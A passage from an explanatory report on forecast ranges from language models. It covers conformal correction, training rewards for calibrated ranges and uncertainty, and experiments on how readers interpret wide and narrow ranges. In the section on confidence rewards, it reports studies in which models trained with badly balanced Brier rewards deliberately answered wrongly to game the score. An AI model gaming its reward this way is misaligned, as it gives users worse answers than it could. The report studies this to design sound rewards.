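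Kumar and colleagues tried this with three groups of tasks. For the easy group, the ranges became 17% narrower, and coverage fell from 99.0% to 97.5%. For the hard group, they became 4% wider, and coverage rose from 96.7% to 98.2%. Coverage was well above 90% in all these cases because of the rounding, so the gain was mainly in width.

The groups must be based on things the manager knows beforehand, such as the number of records or the width of the model's original range, not on the outcome. In Kumar and colleagues' test, coverage was 88.9% for answers that people gave the lowest rating, compared with 98% overall. Grouping by outcome may explain part of this gap, but the judge also overrated these answers by an average of 1.7 points.

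*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) corrected a neural network's 90% ranges for British electricity prices in 2025. The correction raised overall coverage to 91%, but coverage stayed at 51% in hours when the price went above £150 per megawatt-hour, and at 12% when it went above £200. Selecting hours by their price explains only part of this, because two other forecasting methods did much better in the same hours. The correction moved every hour's bounds by the same small amount, which wasn't enough to reach the price spikes. A firm that can survive small overruns but not a huge one should therefore check its worst cases directly.

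### When the cases or the model change

Exchangeability fails if the new cases differ from the old ones. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) points out that the standard method weights all past cases equally, so any such difference can cause coverage errors.

Small differences between the calibration data and the test data may do little harm. *SAGA* (2026) describes a forecasting model that used the logarithmic correction. Its calibration data came from the 1980–1982 cohorts and its test data from the 1983–1985 cohorts, and coverage was within half a percentage point of the nominal level throughout.

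A new version of the language model is a bigger change, because its errors may be quite different. The manager can ask the new version about the same finished projects and compute a new correction. This takes little effort, but it works only if the new version's training data doesn't include those projects' outcomes.

If the mix of projects changes, the manager can weight past cases unequally. Suppose complex migrations made up 20% of past cases and will make up 60% of future ones. Each past complex case then counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times, and each simple one counts 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. The manager adds up the weights, starting from the smallest score, and uses the score at which the total reaches the required share instead of the *k*-th smallest score. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and errors within each type haven't changed. Coverage becomes less stable, however, because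 100 cases with these weights provide only about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones.

Adaptive methods respond to change without anyone having to describe it. They adjust the correction after every outcome. For example, the manager could raise the logarithmic correction by 0.09 after each miss and lower it by 0.01 after each hit. After *T* projects with *M* misses, the total change in the correction is

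0.09*M* − 0.01(*T* − *M*) = 0.1 × (*M* − 0.1*T*).

Dividing by 0.1*T* gives a miss rate of 10% plus the total change divided by 0.1*T*. If the correction stays within limits, the second term shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, so coverage approaches 90% even if the projects keep changing.

This can take a long time. If the correction has to rise by 0.5, the share of misses will be 35% over the first 20 projects and 10.5% over the first 1,000. Adaptive methods therefore suit hourly or daily forecasts better than projects that take months. They also don't fix uneven coverage. For the electricity prices, a correction based on recent errors brought overall coverage to exactly 90%, but coverage above £200 was only 19%.

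### Text answers

For multiple-choice questions, conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a range. The score for a past question is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Suppose the 18th smallest of 19 scores is 0.85. The 90% set for a new question then includes every option to which the model gives at least 15%. If the model gives four options 55%, 25%, 12% and 8%, the set contains the first two.

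The members of such a set have no order, so the measure of sharpness is the number of members instead of the width. Open-ended answers are harder because there is no fixed list of options, and someone must decide which differently worded answers count as correct. A project's duration doesn't require that judgment, because the manager learns the correct answer when the project ends.

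## Training models to give better ranges

A corrected range can have the right coverage and still be too wide to plan with. Training changes the model itself, ideally so that it gives narrow ranges when it knows a lot and wide ones when it knows little. The usual training signals don't reward good ranges, so this requires one that does.

### What ordinary training rewards

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in existing text. If a text says that a migration took 40 days and each digit is a token, the loss for that number is

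−ln P(4) − ln P(0 after 4).

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the correct digits. A model that put the rest of its probability on 39 therefore gets the same loss as one that put it on 91, although 39 is nearly right. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* adds that an error in an early digit usually makes the number far less accurate than an error in a later digit, and that a loss computed separately for each token ignores this difference.

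This is less harmful than it sounds because the loss is a proper score. A model with unlimited data would do best by giving every number its true probability, but a model with limited data has to learn from examples that 39 is close to 40.

Developers often then give the model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as well as a well-founded answer and stated confidence has no effect. If they instead penalise the squared error of a number, the model scores best by always answering with the mean, so its repeated answers bunch together and the ranges built from them shrink.

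The training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant can make its forecasts worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares raw and chat versions of Llama 3.1 on simulated series that crash. At the longest forecast horizon, the chat version's CRPS was at least ten times the raw version's on 41% of the series for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. A gap that large never occurred on series that followed a straight line.

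### Rewarding a group of answers

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, reward the spread of a model's answers as well as their accuracy. The model answers each question 12 times, and the group of answers gets the reward

−(1/*K*) Σ |*p*ₖ − *y*| + (1/2*K*²) Σ Σ |*p*ₖ − *p*ₗ|,

where *K* is the number of answers, *p*ₖ is one answer and *y* is the truth. The first term rewards answers for being close to the truth, and the second rewards them for being far from each other. Together they are the negative of the CRPS of a distribution that gives each answer equal probability.

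Each answer's reward is the group's reward minus what the group would have got without that answer. In an example adapted from the paper, the migration takes 40 days and three answers are 30, 35 and 55 days.

| Answer | Squared-error reward | Contribution to the group's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | −100 | +0.6 |
| 35 days | −25 | +1.8 |
| 55 days | −225 | +1.8 |

The 55-day answer is the worst on its own, but the group needs it because it is the only one above the true value.

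Park and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3-4B separately on five tasks: predicting a program's running time or memory use from its code, and predicting three properties of molecules. The average error for running times was 0.013 milliseconds after ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples with known answers) and 0.011 milliseconds after training with the group reward. The table shows the typical error for the molecules, and the standard deviation of the answers after training with the group reward.

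| Property | Error, ordinary fine-tuning | Error, squared-error reward | Error, group reward | Spread, group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydration energy | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.36 | 0.31 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Solubility | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.26 |

Coverage of 90% ranges was off by an average of 3 percentage points across the five tasks with the group reward, 15 with ordinary fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward. But Park and colleagues measured coverage after rescaling every method's spread with the same after-the-fact correction, and they don't report coverage without it.

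The uncorrected ranges were probably far too narrow, because the errors in the table are three to eight times the spread. If the errors follow a bell curve and the spread is the same for every molecule, the uncorrected 90% ranges would contain the truth only 17% to 37% of the time. The 3-point figure suggests that the group reward made the widths better relative to each other, so that simple rescaling could fix them. Rescaling can't help when a model gives the same answer every time, which may be why the squared-error reward did so badly.

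The spread may be narrow because every training question has a single known answer, and the group's reward is highest when all 12 replies equal it. On the two code tasks, each of about 6,000 training examples could appear up to 13 times, so the model could memorise them.

The group reward gave the best CRPS on four tasks, but on running times it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning (0.339 against 0.307, lower is better). Park and colleagues attribute this to a few difficult programs and note that the ranking reverses without the worst 2% of cases. But users most need a wide range in those cases, so the comparison should include them.

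### Training on digit probabilities

*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the digit probabilities directly. The method can also learn from outcomes that are only partly known. For example, if a migration is still unfinished after 60 days, the training raises the total probability of all durations above 60 days.

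Adding up those numbers one by one would be slow, but whole groups share their first digits. In the earlier made-up example, the model's first digit was 2 with probability 60%, 3 with 30% and 4 with 10%. The probability of 25 to 40 days has three parts:

- 2 followed by 5 or more: 60% × 80% = 48%
- 3 followed by anything: 30%
- 4 followed by 0: 10% × 60% = 6%

The total is 84%, calculated without the second-digit probabilities after a 3. The method skips more probabilities as the number of digits grows. For example, the range from 237 to 684 contains 448 whole numbers, but calculating its probability requires the next-digit probabilities at only five points. The same method finds the 5% and 95% quantiles without sampling any answers.

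Yan and colleagues compared this with two common shortcuts, discarding the incomplete outcomes and replacing each with a single number. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Data | Measure | Exact method | Discard | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, about 10% exact outcomes | Error of the distribution (× 1,000) | 7.0 | 15.9 | 29.2 |
| Heart-safety tests of drugs | Negative log-likelihood | 4.68 | 5.08 | 4.96 |
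| Running times of programs | CRPS (thousandths of a millisecond) | 8.3 | 8.9 | 10.2 |

On the heart-safety tests, discarding the incomplete outcomes was slightly better for the outcomes that were known exactly (6.79 against 6.86). For the running times, Yan and colleagues created the incomplete outcomes by cutting off 45% of the training cases at invented time limits. Real cut-offs may fit the method less well, because it assumes that whatever hid the exact value didn't otherwise depend on that value. This assumption fails if a firm cancels the migrations that are going worst.

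The digit sums also make it possible to train on the CRPS. In the same made-up example, the model gives an 84% chance of finishing within 30 days. If the migration takes 40 days, the correct probability for that threshold is 0, so the squared error is 0.84², or 0.71. The CRPS adds up these squared errors over all thresholds. Yan and colleagues sample a few thresholds and weight them so that the estimate is right on average.

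With exact outcomes, training on the CRPS produced a test CRPS of 0.220, while the ordinary digit-by-digit loss produced 0.217. The digit-by-digit loss did slightly better even though, unlike the CRPS, it ignores how far apart numbers such as 39 and 91 are. The comparison used 8,000 artificial training examples, and the result could differ with fewer. The main results also don't report how often the 90% ranges contained the actual outcome.

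### Rewards for stated confidence

Both methods train a model's distribution of single-number answers. Training a model to *state* its uncertainty has mostly involved one probability per answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, with the reward

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared part is the Brier score. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then *p*². The model gains both from answering better and from being honest about its confidence.

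On questions that require combining several texts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for a model trained with RLCR, compared with 37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Their accuracy was almost the same (62% against 63%). Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its gap only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

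The balance between the two parts matters. With the Brier score alone, the expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), so a model can get the maximum of zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model trained this way got almost every question wrong.

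Models can also cheat selectively, on hard questions. If the Brier part counts double, the expected reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. RLCR's reward avoided this, but another reward that passes Tan and colleagues' theoretical test cut accuracy on easy mathematics problems from 53% to 33%, so a sound incentive doesn't guarantee good training.

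This form of cheating shouldn't carry over to ranges, because the model can't choose how long the migration takes. But if every range that contains the truth earned a bonus, the model could exploit this by making its ranges enormous. The Brier score carries over directly, because the CRPS is the Brier score summed over all thresholds.

Training on different scores can produce different models, even when the same answer is ideal under each score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used five proper scores to train GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. The gap between stated probabilities and outcomes fell from 11 points to 4 with the logarithmic score and 6 with the Brier score, but only to 10 with a score that concentrates on probabilities near 50%. By analogy, a model trained on the CRPS, which penalises distant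 misses lightly, might give good central estimates but poor 90% ranges.

### Training on the interval score

Qin and Andriushchenko propose their log interval score as a training reward. No published study seems to have trained a language model to write ranges this way yet.

Some work comes close. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains GPT-OSS-20B to state probabilities for eight bands of program speed-up, with a reward that combines the CRPS with a point for naming the right band. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) includes an interval score in its reward, but its model works on tables of data and gives confidence intervals instead of prediction intervals.

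Fine-tuning a model to predict quantiles with the pinball loss is equivalent to training it on the interval score, because the interval score is proportional to the sum of the two bounds' pinball losses. The time-series forecasting models in *Timestral* (2026) are trained on the pinball loss alone. Park and colleagues added an output layer to a language model and trained it with a quantile loss. The model's estimates were worse on all five tasks than with their group reward, but they don't compare the quality of the ranges.

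Anyone who trains a model with the interval score should check how the training method compares rewards. GRPO, a popular method, samples several responses to a question and reinforces those whose rewards are above the group's average. Its standard version also divides each reward's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation, which can reverse the incentive to give honest ranges.

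Suppose half of the model's ranges run from 20 to 30 days and half from 20 to 40. The migration has a 90% chance of taking 20 to 30 days and a 10% chance of taking more than 40. The wider range scores 10 points worse if the migration takes 20 to 30 days and 190 points better if it takes more than 40, so it is 10 points better on average. After the division, a lead of 10 points counts as much as a lead of 190, so training favours the narrow range, which scores better nine times out of ten.

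Turtel and colleagues leave out the division to preserve the incentives of their scores, as does *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). Park and colleagues keep it, which may have contributed to their narrow spreads.

Unreadable answers need a penalty too. Turtel and colleagues used a penalty at least as bad as the score for the worst valid forecast. The interval score has no worst value, so a very bad range can score worse than any fixed penalty, and a model could learn to give unreadable answers to hard questions. Asking only about quantities with known limits, and keeping the bounds within those limits, would solve this by giving the score a worst value.

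### Training or correcting afterwards

The manager with 19 finished projects should correct the model's ranges instead of training the model. A conformal correction needs at least 9 past cases for a 90% range, while most of these studies used 6,000 to 20,000 training examples. No firm has thousands of database migrations to train on, although news events can supply thousands of general forecasting questions, as in *Future-as-Label* (2026).

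Correction also works with any model that returns text, whereas training requires the model's weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. Each of Park and colleagues' training runs took one to two days on four H100 chips, for a model much smaller than the leading ones. Even after training, their model had a much higher error for hydration energy than a specialised model of molecules (2.36 against 1.48).

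The best evidence on new kinds of question comes from Damani and colleagues, who compared RLCR with a separate model trained afterwards to judge whether answers were right. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, after training on the questions that require combining several texts.

| Method | Same kind of question | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
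| Untrained model | 53 | 40 |
| Reward for correctness | 37 | 46 |
| The same, with a separate judge | 7 | 24 |
| RLCR | 3 | 21 |

RLCR kept some of its benefit on other questions, but the remaining gap of 21 points is large, and RLCR did only slightly better than the separate judge. These results are for single probabilities, so they may not hold for ranges. A conformal correction has no guarantee on new kinds of question either.

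A company with thousands of recorded deliveries could combine training with conformal prediction. For example, it could train a model to predict the size of its own errors, as *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) does for numerical estimates. The company could then make each range's width proportional to the predicted error, and set the proportion by conformal prediction on deliveries the model didn't see in training.

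## How readers interpret wide and narrow ranges

The manager uses past outcomes to correct the model's range of 20 to 30 days, which widens it to about 13 to 45 days. The new range is more likely to contain the true value, but a colleague may conclude from it that the model has very little information about migrations.

A range can be wide because the forecaster knows little or because the forecaster chose a high confidence level. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 25 days, with a 90% range of 20 to 30 days. The same forecaster could give 23 to 27 days as a 50% range or 17 to 33 days as a 99% range. The wider ranges are more likely to be right, although the forecaster's knowledge is the same. Now suppose two calibrated forecasters give 90% ranges, one usually around "20 to 30 days" and the other around "10 to 60 days". They are right equally often, but the first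 knows more. If the confidence level isn't stated, a reader can't tell why a range is wide.

### Two meanings of "certain"

*Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) tested how people deal with this ambiguity. The first five experiments had 923 participants, of whom 741 were paid online workers in the US and most of the rest were British students. Participants compared forecasts from fictional teams of climate scientists. For example, one team predicted temperatures would rise by 1.1 to 6.4°C by 2099, and the other predicted 2.2 to 5.4°C. Neither forecast came with a probability.

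Some participants had to say which forecast "conveys" more certainty or more uncertainty. Most said that the wide range conveyed more uncertainty, which is sensible when the forecasts have no stated confidence level. Others had to say which forecast was more likely or more certain "to be correct". The wide range includes every temperature in the narrow one, so it is at least as likely to be correct, whichever team knows more. But only about 40% chose it, while about 25% chose the narrow range and most of the rest called the two equal.

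The 40% figure depends partly on which answers participants could choose. The fourth experiment removed the "equal" option, and a majority then chose the wide range as more certain to be correct, according to the paper's *Supplementary materials*. Across both kinds of question, Løhre and colleagues found that 45% of participants treated the narrow range as more certain and 26% the wide one. These averages leave out the fourth experiment and depend on how many people were asked each question, so they don't measure how people think in general.

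People might accept a wide range more readily if the quantity itself varies. Teigen's (2022) review of this research, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, points out that a wide range for the price of a flight may reflect good knowledge of the market, while a wide range for the distance flown suggests ignorance. But in the first two climate experiments, describing the forecasts as covering "different countries" or "different parts of the world" didn't significantly change participants' choices. The description was only a few words long, so many participants may have missed it.

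In the sixth experiment, 105 students in Oslo read an explanation of both views and rated how intuitive, natural, appealing, logical and complicated each was. They slightly preferred the view that wide ranges signal uncertainty, rating it an average of 0.42 points higher on a 7-point scale. The difference had a standard deviation of 1.32 points between students, so if it followed a bell curve, more than a third of them preferred the other view. Students who did well on a reasoning test found both views somewhat more intuitive.

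Løhre and Teigen (2017), in *Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts*, had already found these two ways of thinking in five other experiments. They asked some people whether confident forecasts would have wider or narrower ranges, and others whether precise forecasts would come with higher or lower confidence. "Distributional" thinkers considered wide ranges more probable, while "associative" thinkers considered them more uncertain. Distributional answers were somewhat more common when people could compare wide and narrow ranges side by side, and associative answers were slightly more common when people saw only one. People reading a model's forecasts also usually see only one range at a time.

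Stating a range's probability seems to remove much of the ambiguity about what its width means. In the first experiment in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), two geologists predicted how far lava would flow without giving probabilities, and 88% of the 250 participants thought the geologist with the narrow range was more certain. In the second experiment, one geologist gave a narrow 50% range for the extent of a flood and the other gave a wide 90% range, and 87% of participants thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain. But participants saw both probabilities together, so "90%" might help less when a reader has nothing to compare it with.

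### When a narrow miss is better than a wide hit

People sometimes prefer a range that they know to be wrong. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) explains this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one example, participants knew that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987, but 90% of them preferred the estimate "140 to 150" to "50 to 300". For the air distance between Chicago and New York, which is 713 miles, 90% preferred "730 to 780" to "700 to 1,500".

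Their model measures inaccuracy by comparing the error with the precision the speaker claimed:

|truth − midpoint of the range| / width of the range.

A range's error can be measured as the ratio of the distance between its midpoint and the truth to its width. With 159 UN members, "120 to 140" has a ratio of about 1.5 and "130 to 132" has a ratio of 14, although their midpoints are almost equally far from the truth. *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) illustrates the intuition with John, who promises to arrive at "5:00 pm", and Bill, who promises "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15, but John seems later because he promised more precision. Widening a range lowers the ratio but makes the range less informative, and people's preferences depend on both.

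The interval score gives a way to check when preferring the narrow range is reasonable. If a narrow range misses by a distance *d* and a wide one contains the truth, the narrow range has the better score when

extra width of the wide range > (2/α) × *d*.

The table applies this to the two examples and to the manager's migration, which took 40 days.

| Narrow range | Wide range | Extra width | Miss | Narrow range scores better at levels below |
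|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 to 150 members | 50 to 300 members | 240 | 9 | 92.5% |
| 730 to 780 miles | 700 to 1,500 miles | 750 | 17 | 95.5% |
| 20 to 30 days | 15 to 50 days | 25 | 10 | 20% |

At the 90% level, the score matches the participants' preference for the narrow range in both of the experiment's examples. The wide ranges were so wide, and the narrow ones missed by so little, that the narrow ranges were more useful. But a manager who still preferred "20 to 30 days" after the migration took 40 days would be giving too much weight to precision. The harm from a miss also depends on how the range is used. Being off by nine members matters little to someone who is merely curious about the United Nations, but a firm that cancels its old database on day 31 may lose a lot.

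A bold prediction can show more knowledge than a safe one. Teigen and colleagues describe an experiment by McKenzie and Amin in which one student predicts that the next person to enter a room will be taller than 6 feet 8 inches, and another predicts that the person will be shorter than that. The person turns out to be 6 feet 7, and most participants prefer the first prediction even though it was wrong. This is reasonable because the first student seems to have known that someone very tall was coming, while the second prediction would be right about almost anyone.

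Precision isn't a reliable sign of knowledge. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers should be, and people often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, particularly when they knew little. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid choosing between an answer they doubted and one too vague to be useful.

In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) measured how strongly people favour informativeness. They asked 43 students for 95% ranges on 42 general-knowledge questions, and the ranges contained the truth 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median student would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. A range of 200 to 260 million for the US population would then run from below zero to 740 million.

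They suggest treating people's ranges as a guide to the size of the error, not as limits on the truth. In their three studies, the typical error was about 0.7 to 1.1 times the width of the range, and wider ranges went with larger errors (correlations of 0.71 to 0.82). The correlations probably overstate how well people knew the limits of their own knowledge, because the questions ranged from dates to the height of Mount Everest in feet, and quantities with large numbers tend to have both wide ranges and large errors.

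Someone who reads ranges this way would misinterpret a calibrated one. If errors follow a bell curve, the median error is only about a fifth of the width of a 90% range. A reader used to other people's ranges might take "20 to 30 days" to mean a typical error of 7 to 11 days, when a calibrated 90% range implies about 2 days.

### Judging a range after the outcome

Once people know the outcome, they tend to judge a range as right if it contains the outcome and wrong if it doesn't. In Teigen and colleagues' flood experiment, one geologist gave 4 to 7 km as a 50% range and the other gave 2 to 9 km as a 90% range. Both ranges fit almost exactly the same bell curve. The flood then reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, depending on the group. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right), participants rated the 90% range 6.1 on average and the 50% range 3.2.

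A 50% range should miss half the time, so one miss is hardly evidence against it. The participants used the stated probabilities to judge which geologist was more certain but seem to have ignored these probabilities when judging who was correct. A manager who shows colleagues calibrated 50% ranges should therefore expect them to call about half of the ranges wrong.

How close the outcome was to the best estimate mattered much less to readers than whether the range contained it. In another experiment, with 170 Norwegian students, some saw a flood forecast of 2 to 8 km with 5 km as the most likely value, and others saw 5 to 7 km with 6 km as the most likely. The flood reached 8 km. Students rated the wide forecast, which contained the outcome, as more correct, although its best estimate was further off. Including probabilities of 90% and 70% in the forecasts made no significant difference.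 More numerate students distinguished even more sharply between the two forecasts.

The fourth experiment tested more outcomes. One hydrologist predicted that a lake would "most likely" rise by 40 cm and another that it would "most likely" rise by 20 to 60 cm. Ratings of the single number fell steadily as the actual rise went from 40 to 50, 60 and 70 cm. Ratings of the range were about the same at 40, 50 and 60 cm and much lower at 70 cm. The experiment had no outcome between 60 and 70 cm, so it can't show whether people would judge the range as harshly after a rise of 61 cm as after one of 70 cm. They probably wouldn't, because participants in the other experiments generally judged small misses less harshly than large ones.

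These results don't necessarily conflict with people's preference for "140 to 150" UN members, because one set of participants rated how correct a forecast was and the other chose the estimate they preferred. The wide ranges for the UN and Chicago were also 25 and 16 times as wide as the narrow ones, compared with about 2 times for the flood and 5 times for the lava.

The wording of the upper bound also affects how readers judge a forecast. In the last experiment, 195 students saw a range of 20 to 60 cm for the lake and filled in how far it "can" rise. Most wrote 60 cm. When the actual rise was 70 cm, they still considered the statement fairly accurate, because saying the lake "can" rise 60 cm doesn't rule out a larger rise.

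### Where in the range people expect the truth

A range with a probability doesn't show which values inside it are most likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, gave people ranges and asked how likely they thought the different values inside were. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants could say that all values were equally likely, that the middle was most likely or that the ends were. Roughly equal numbers chose the first two answers, and a few chose the third. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level made people less likely to say that all values were equally likely or that the ends were most likely.

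More numerate people were more likely to choose the shape with a peak in the middle. But Rinne and Mazzocco found that highly numerate people were more prone to assume a roughly flat distribution, even though their estimates were more accurate overall. It is therefore hard to predict from someone's numeracy how they will read a range. In *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts*, people's estimates resembled a bell curve.

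For a 90% range of 20 to 30 days, the shape of the distribution makes a moderate difference. On a bell curve, a migration has a 49% chance of taking 23 to 27 days and a 16% chance of taking more than 28. If the probability inside the range is spread evenly, with 5% still left on each side, these chances become 36% and 23%.

Some readers can take the worst value in a range as the true one even when they are also given a best estimate, at least when the subject is frightening. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes an early study by Johnson and Slovic about the risk of cancer from a chemical in drinking water. Participants read that the most likely risk was 1 in a million, but that it could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half of them thought the highest number was the correct one.

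A bell curve can be the wrong shape for a duration. Suppose the 90% range is 15 to 50 days and the duration is lognormal. The midpoint of the range is 32.5 days, but the median is about 27. A reader who imagines a bell curve would put the chance of taking longer than 32.5 days at 50%, when it is only 32%. Giving the median along with the range prevents this mistake.

In two studies, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (*Seeing What You Want to See*, 2017) found that people's motivations and worldviews affected which values in an ambiguous range they considered likely. Differences in numeracy and general reasoning ability didn't explain this. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, and in one case a graph reportedly eliminated it. So a colleague who wants the migration to go ahead might read "20 to 30 days" as about 20, and one who opposes it might read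 it as about 30.

### What people mean by a "likely" cost

Many ranges come with a word, such as "likely", instead of a percentage. Official scales usually reserve "likely" for probabilities above about 60%, and the UN's climate panel sets the minimum at 66%. In *What is a "likely" amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) ran six studies with 2,228 participants and found that people call amounts in the middle of a distribution "likely", even when the part they choose has a low probability.

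In the second study, participants saw a bar chart of possible costs for a large construction project, centred on £105 million. One group filled in two numbers for the range of "likely" costs, and the other did the same for the "most likely" costs. The average width was £45 million for "likely" and £38 million for "most likely", a difference that could be due to chance. A fifth of the "likely" group and a third of the "most likely" group chose only the middle bar, £100 to £110 million, which had a probability of about 15%. But participants put the probability of their range at around 70% whether they chose one bar, three or five.

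Printing the percentages on the bars hardly helped. In the third study, 43 people in the "likely" group chose a narrow range in the middle. Only ten of them gave the 15% or 16% shown on the chart, and most gave a probability above 50%.

This can cause a misunderstanding between the person who gives a range and the person who reads it. Other participants in the second study didn't see the chart and only read that experts considered costs of £90 to £120 million likely. On average, they put the probability of that range at 71%, compared with about 42% in the chart. If the manager calls the middle of a cost distribution "likely", readers may greatly underestimate the risk of an overrun.

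A model's unlabelled ranges might happen to match what readers expect. When the QuantSightBench prompt didn't specify a confidence level, two models' ranges contained the true value nearly 71% of the time, and 71% is the probability that readers inferred from "likely". But the models' coverage could be quite different for migrations.

### From human experts to models

The ranges in these experiments came from people, usually fictional scientists, so the results don't directly show how readers interpret a model's answer. The findings about bounds, the shape of the distribution and the word "likely" probably apply to models too, because they depend mostly on how readers interpret the numbers and words themselves.

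Readers take an expert's narrow range as a sign of knowledge, but it is less clear that they would do the same with a model's. People know that experts choose how precise to be, and they may not think of software that way. If they do make this inference, it could easily be wrong. Some models gave much the same ranges whatever confidence level they were asked for, and a conformal correction can widen a range even when the model and its information stay the same. Someone comparing an uncorrected "20 to 30 days" from one tool with a corrected "13 to 45 days" from another might trust the first tool more because its range is narrower, when it may be narrower only because nobody had checked the tool's ranges against past projects.

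The participants also differ from the manager, since they were students and online workers. Løhre and colleagues argue that these groups are better educated than the general public, so the public might favour narrow ranges even more. That is plausible, but their tests of numeracy didn't clearly predict which range people chose. Their main result held in two languages and three countries, which makes the general tendency more believable than the exact percentages. The share who chose the wide range as more certain to be correct changed with the options offered, so it can't predict how many of the manager's colleagues would misread a range.

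Experience with a model could matter more than education. The participants judged single, made-up forecasts and had nothing at stake, while a manager may use the same model for years. Teigen and colleagues suggest that ranges may be easier to understand when they apply to repeated outcomes. Someone who has kept a model's last ten ranges can count how many missed the actual value instead of guessing the model's reliability from their width.

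## Whether a range changes trust and use of an estimate

The manager can show colleagues the best estimate alone or with the corrected range of 13 to 45 days. Either could be more convincing. People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and in some experiments they preferred advisers who gave more precise estimates, at least when they couldn't easily check who was right. But anyone who knows that migrations run late may distrust an adviser who claims to know the exact number of days.

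Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, tested these two predictions in 12 experiments with 17,615 participants. Participants first predicted an outcome, such as how many points two teams would score, and then saw an adviser's best guess. Some, chosen at random, also saw a range around that guess with a stated probability. The adviser was a statistical model in ten experiments and a person in two. Participants earned extra money if their final answers were accurate.

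In ten experiments, participants chose between their own prediction and the adviser's. In the other two, they could revise their prediction, and Gaertig and Simmons measured the weight they gave to the advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If the manager first guesses 40 days, sees an estimate of 25 and settles on 34, the weight is 6/15, or 0.4. The table shows how often participants chose the advice, or the weight they gave it.

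| Prediction | Participants | Level of range | Without a range | With a range | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball points | 381 | 75% | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| Basketball points | 377 | 90% | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| Basketball points, one choice for all games | 376 | 90% | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| Baseball hits | 1,076 | 90% | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| Baseball hits | 1,222 | 90% | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
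| Baseball hits, random advice | 1,233 | 90% | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| Baseball hits, good or random advice | 1,205 | 90% | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
| American football points | 1,156 | 75% | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
| American football points | 3,842 | 75% | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| American football points | 1,166 | 75% | 0.30 (weight) | 0.32 (weight) | No |
| US deaths from COVID-19 | 3,622 | 95% | 0.48 (weight) | 0.52 (weight) | Yes |
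| Other people's survey answers | 1,959 | 75% | 34.8% | 40.6% | Yes |
| The same experiment | | 95% | 34.8% | 40.8% | Yes |

Advice with a range did better in 11 of the 12 experiments. If ranges made no difference, the chance of at least 11 results in their favour would be about 0.3%. But the effect was small, about 3 percentage points in the sports experiments and 6 points for the survey answers. Most participants still preferred their own predictions, even though the statistical models were more accurate on average when the advice was meant to be good.

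Gaertig and Simmons's earlier *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 experiments with 4,806 participants, helps explain why confident advisers can still seem more persuasive. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. So the manager can say "13 to 45 days, 90% sure" without losing credibility, but may lose some by adding "I really don't know".

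### Why a range might persuade

One explanation is that a range makes the adviser look more competent. In the experiment with survey answers, participants rated the accuracy of each piece of advice from 1 to 9. The average rating was 5.4 without a range, 5.7 with a 75% range and 5.8 with a 95% range, even though the best guesses were the same.

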